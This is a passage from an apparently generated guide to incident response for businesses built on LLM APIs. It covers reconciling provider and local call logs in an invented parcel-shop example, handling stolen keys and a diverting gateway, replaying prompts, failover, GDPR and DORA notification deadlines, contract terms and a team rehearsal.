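| In both, with a different model or region | Someone changed the endpoint's settings or routing | An alias moved, a planned fallback, an upgrade that the deployer forgot |

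Both lists should use UTC and include failed calls. The comparison needs a record of individual calls, which the Bedrock and Azure logs provide if the deployer turned them on in time. Many providers' ordinary usage pages give only totals.

#### An invented example

These figures are invented. On the day of its incident, the shop finds 43,200 calls in P and 40,150 in D. 40,000 calls match, 3,200 appear only in P, and 150 appear only in D. In 1,100 of the matching calls, the reported model version differs from the one the shop requested.

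The two leftover groups may overlap. A call that timed out has a request identifier in the provider's record but none in the shop's log, so matching by identifier leaves it in both groups. The shop therefore compares the leftovers by time, key and number of input tokens, and pairs up 80 of them.

| What the shop finds | Only in P | Only in D |
|---|---|---|
| The same calls, without an identifier in the log | 80 | 80 |
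| Retries by the client library that the log missed | 620 | – |
| Calls from an unknown network address, 02:00 to 04:00 | 2,500 | – |
| Requests that never reached the provider | – | 10 |
| Successful answers with identifiers the provider doesn't recognise | – | 60 |
| Total | 3,200 | 150 |

The 620 retries came from the shop's own servers within seconds of a logged call. They need no emergency action, but the shop should start recording each attempt.

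The 2,500 calls from an unknown address were for an expensive model that the assistant doesn't use, so the shop treats them as theft. It has already revoked the key. It now checks whether the thief read any stored answers, reports the charges to the provider and looks for the leak. The calls began 12 hours before the gateway company's email, and there may have been more on earlier days, so the shop repeats the comparison for each day back to the key's creation.

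The 60 unrecognised answers all came through the gateway between 11:00 and 12:00. The shop asks the gateway company which provider produced them. The gateway might have legitimately answered repeated questions from a cache or used another account during an outage. Until the gateway company can show that one of these happened, the shop stops using the gateway and assumes an unknown company has the text of those 60 conversations.

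The 1,100 calls with a different version arrived between 16:10 and 16:34. The shop was sending about 2,750 calls an hour, so nearly every call in those 24 minutes went to the other version. A temporary fallback fits this better than a moved alias, because the new version would have stayed if an alias had moved. The gateway's settings confirm the fallback. The shop doesn't need to replace any keys, but it reviews the answers from those calls and changes the gateway so that it reports every fallback.

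The other 38,900 calls match in every field, but someone may still have tampered with them. A hostile gateway can forward a request normally and then rewrite the answer, leaving both records in agreement. Comparing token counts may reveal added or removed text, but a small change of wording could leave the count almost the same. Calls that passed through a malicious component therefore remain suspect even if they match.

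### When the provider gives only hourly totals

With only hourly totals, the deployer can't match individual calls. It can only calculate the number of unlogged calls minus the number of missing ones for each hour, so an unlogged call and a missing call in the same hour cancel out. Over the whole day, the shop would see a difference of 3,050 calls, but not the 3,200 unlogged calls and 150 missing ones that produced it.

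Three hours from the same invented day show what this hides.

| Hour | P | D | Difference | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00–03:00 | 1,350 | 95 | 1,255 | 1,250 stolen calls and 5 unlogged retries |
| 11:00–12:00 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 0 | 60 calls that the gateway sent elsewhere and 60 unlogged retries |
| 16:00–17:00 | 2,775 | 2,750 | 25 | 25 unlogged retries, and 1,100 calls to another version |

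The theft is still obvious because the thief chose an hour when the shop was almost idle. The gateway's 60 diverted calls can no longer be seen. The version change shows up only if the provider breaks down its totals by model.

The shop can learn something about the extra calls from other totals. If the 1,250 extra calls came with 25 million extra input tokens, they averaged 20,000 tokens each, more than ten times the length of the shop's parcel question. This would be a strong sign that another application was using the key.

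A deployer should also know the normal gap between the two records. If unlogged retries and failed connections usually leave a gap of about 610 calls a day, a gap of 3,050 is about 2,440 above normal. But a thief who makes only 20 calls an hour could stay within the ordinary variation, so hourly totals can't rule out a small theft. They also can't show which customers a diversion affected.

The provider's support staff may be willing to look up a sample of identifiers. In the example, a random sample of 100 logged calls would have an 86% chance of missing all 60 diverted ones. Choosing calls that were unusually slow or that came through the suspected gateway should work better.

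### Finding and reviewing the affected answers

The comparison gives the shop two groups of answers to check: the 60 that the gateway may have sent elsewhere and the 1,100 from another version. The trace number in each log record links it to the conversation, the customer and any tool calls. Reviewers should begin with answers that caused an action, because a wrong refund or address change may still be doing harm. If 40 answers in the second group caused an action, the shop reviews those 40 and all 60 in the first group.

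Staff can check a random sample of the remaining 1,060 answers. If they read 100 and find nothing wrong, up to about 30 of the 1,060 could still be bad, at the usual 95% confidence level. That might be acceptable for parcel times but not for medical advice.

The search should extend past the end of the incident. An application normally sends earlier messages back to the model, so an altered answer from 11:30 can influence later answers in the same conversation, even after the shop has removed the gateway. Bad answers may also remain in a cache, a customer's record or a code repository. The shop should clear its caches and restart affected conversations from a point before the incident.

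If the shop has deleted the text and kept only metadata, it may have to undo risky actions one by one or ask customers to check what they received.

#### Replaying old prompts

The shop can resend an old prompt through a trusted route and compare the new answer with the old one. This helps check whether a different version handles that type of request differently, or whether the old answer was unusual enough to suggest that someone changed it.

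Rerunning a logged request can't reproduce the original answer exactly, because the model samples tokens randomly and calculations differ slightly between servers. The provider may also have updated its serving software or retired the snapshot. If the original answer relied on live data, such as a parcel's location on a courier's website, that data will have changed too.

Running each prompt several times gives a better comparison. If the diverted call approved a refund and the trusted route refuses it ten times out of ten, the old answer is suspicious. This isn't proof of tampering, because a model that approves the refund a quarter of the time would still refuse ten times in a row about 6% of the time. If the trusted route approves four times and refuses six, the old answer was probably normal variation.

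During a replay, the shop should use its stored instructions, earlier messages and tool results, and switch off the real tools so that a test can't issue a second refund. It should leave out any material that an attacker may have added, unless the test runs on an isolated machine. Each replay sends the customer's text to a provider again, so the shop needs to check that its privacy terms allow this.

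### Switching to a second provider

Failover, which means moving an application to a backup service, keeps the application available while the main provider investigates, but only if the backup avoids the part that failed. If the client library contains malware, a new provider's key will pass through the same library. Choosing another model behind a malicious gateway doesn't help either.

A company that uses Claude directly from Anthropic could keep a second route through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon would be running the same model, so the answers should change little. This would help after a breach of Anthropic's own API, but not if the fault were in the model's weights, because both services would have it. A model from another developer would avoid that problem but would bring more untested behavior. It may refuse different requests, call tools with different values or ignore an instruction that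 Claude follows.

The backup therefore needs to pass the shop's fixed test questions before an incident, and again whenever either model changes. A new account's rate limits may also be too low for all of the shop's traffic. The shop should occasionally send the backup a small share of real requests, after checking its rules on storage and location.

Each backup also adds a key that a thief can steal, and nobody may be watching an account that is normally idle. The shop can give the key a very low spending limit and an alert for any use outside a test. Alternatively, it can keep no backup key and create one when needed, which is safer but adds several minutes to the outage. If the provider supports short-lived credentials, the shop can use them and avoid choosing between a stored key and a longer outage.

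Some applications can do without a model for a while, and a partial shutdown is often easier to test than a complete switch. The shop could replace its assistant with a tracking form and a link to its staff. Notion turned off its Insights feature while it investigated the Fireworks breach, and stopped using Fireworks for open-weight models elsewhere in its product.

The shop needs separate conditions for returning to the original supplier. It might require an explanation of how the intruder entered, confirmation that the supplier has closed that route, new credentials, a normal score on the test questions and a day of matching records. A supplier's announcement that the incident is over meets none of these conditions by itself.

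### Who must be told, and when

#### Personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the parcel example, the shop is normally the controller and its model provider is a processor.

A controller must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A report made after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay. GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR* requires a processor to tell the controller "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. If the breach is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the controller must also tell the people affected.

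A controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Suppose the gateway company's Tuesday email mentions only stolen keys, and the company confirms in a second email at 10:00 on Thursday that the intruder copied the shop's conversations. The 72 hours start then and end at 10:00 on Sunday, because weekends count. Under the guidelines, the shop should still investigate the possible breach promptly after the first email.

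The shop doesn't need a complete account by Sunday, because the GDPR lets a controller provide information in phases. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* quotes advice that a company can finish its risk assessment after it has reported the breach. An early, incomplete report is usually the safer choice. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Missing a required report can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*.

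If a thief used a key only to run models and couldn't read any personal data, the GDPR may not require a report. The organization still needs evidence for that conclusion, such as the key's permissions and a record showing that nobody retrieved stored answers. Controllers must document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report.

EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) is a draft common form. A company using it would state when the breach happened, when it detected the breach and which other parties were involved, so it would also need the times established at the start of the response. The public consultation ended on 5 August 2026, and the EDPB had not yet decided when authorities would start using the form.

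These rules may become looser. In October 2026, the Council of the EU proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects no position from the European Parliament before February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a text. Until a new law takes effect, deployers should plan for the current 72-hour deadline.

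#### Banks, insurers and other financial companies

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial companies since January 2025. It covers technology failures as well as attacks, so a serious outage at a model provider can count as an incident even if nobody stole any data. A company decides whether an incident is "major" using criteria such as the number of customers affected, the length of the disruption and the loss of data.

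For a major incident, the company must send its financial regulator:

- a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
- an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice
- a final report within one month of the intermediate report

If a bank learns of an incident at 09:00 and classifies it as major at 15:00, its first notice is due by 19:00. The bank can't wait for the provider's final findings, and it remains responsible to its regulator even when the provider caused the problem.

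DORA also requires certain terms in financial companies' contracts with suppliers. The contract must name the countries or regions where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and require advance notice of any planned change to them. The supplier must help during an incident for free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include inspection rights and a plan for leaving the supplier that allows enough time to move. Few companies that build on LLMs are directly subject to these rules, but other deployers can adopt the same terms.

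One incident may require separate reports under GDPR and DORA. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six EU reporting regimes that the proposed reform would bring together. A deployer should keep a short list of the authorities, customers and insurers it may have to notify, with the deadline and contact address for each.

### Contract terms worth asking for

| Term | Why it matters |
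|---|---|
| Notice within 24 hours of suspected misuse, with the earliest possible date | The deployer can revoke keys before the supplier confirms a theft |
| Records of individual calls, kept for a year and delivered within two days | The deployer can compare P and D by request identifier |
| A copy of the affected data before deletion | The deployer can tell its own customers what they lost |
| An emergency contact who can disable a key at any hour | A theft at night doesn't have to wait until morning |
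| Notice of new subcontractors, regions and default models | The deployer can test the change or refuse it |
| A limit on what the customer pays for fraudulent use | One stolen key is less likely to ruin a small company |

Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting suppliers contain some attacks automatically. A contract could let the provider disable a model key when spending reaches ten times the normal rate. The deployer would accept the risk of a false alarm during a busy sale, so the contract should also say how quickly the deployer can turn the key back on.

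A small organization will usually have to accept a provider's standard terms, but it can compare terms before choosing and cover some gaps with spending limits and its own call log. It can't create the provider's record of individual calls, so access to that record is a good feature to look for when two services are otherwise similar.

### A rehearsal for a small team

Three people can test most of this plan in 90 minutes on a test copy of the application. One organises the exercise and doesn't help the others. The day before, the organiser sends 50 requests with the test key from a program that doesn't write to the call log, and removes ten records from a copy of the log.

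1. For ten minutes, the team reads an invented notice from a supplier: "An intruder may have accessed your stored credentials." It lists every key and kind of data that the supplier holds, and the earliest possible date of theft.
2. For 15 minutes, it revokes the test key and deploys a replacement. The organiser times the outage and checks that the provider refuses the old key.
3. For 20 minutes, it exports the provider's record and compares it with the log. It should find 60 calls that are missing from the log: the 50 extra requests and the ten removed records. If the provider gives only totals, the team will see a difference of 60, and should explain what it can't know.
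4. For 15 minutes, it moves the test application to the backup provider or the tracking form, with all tools switched off.
5. For 15 minutes, it drafts a report to the data protection authority, marking unknown facts as unknown.
6. For the last 15 minutes, it receives a second notice that moves the start of the theft back by three months. It checks whether its logs go back that far and what it would have to change in the report.

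The team should record how long the outage lasted, how many planted calls it found and the oldest day for which it could see both records. It should assign each problem to a person and set a date for fixing it. NIST's guidance also recommends including important suppliers in exercises. If a supplier won't take part, the team can at least send a test message to the supplier's security contact and time the reply.

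Six months later, the team can repeat the exercise with a malicious package or a changed model. The organiser should choose a day when the person who normally manages the keys is away.
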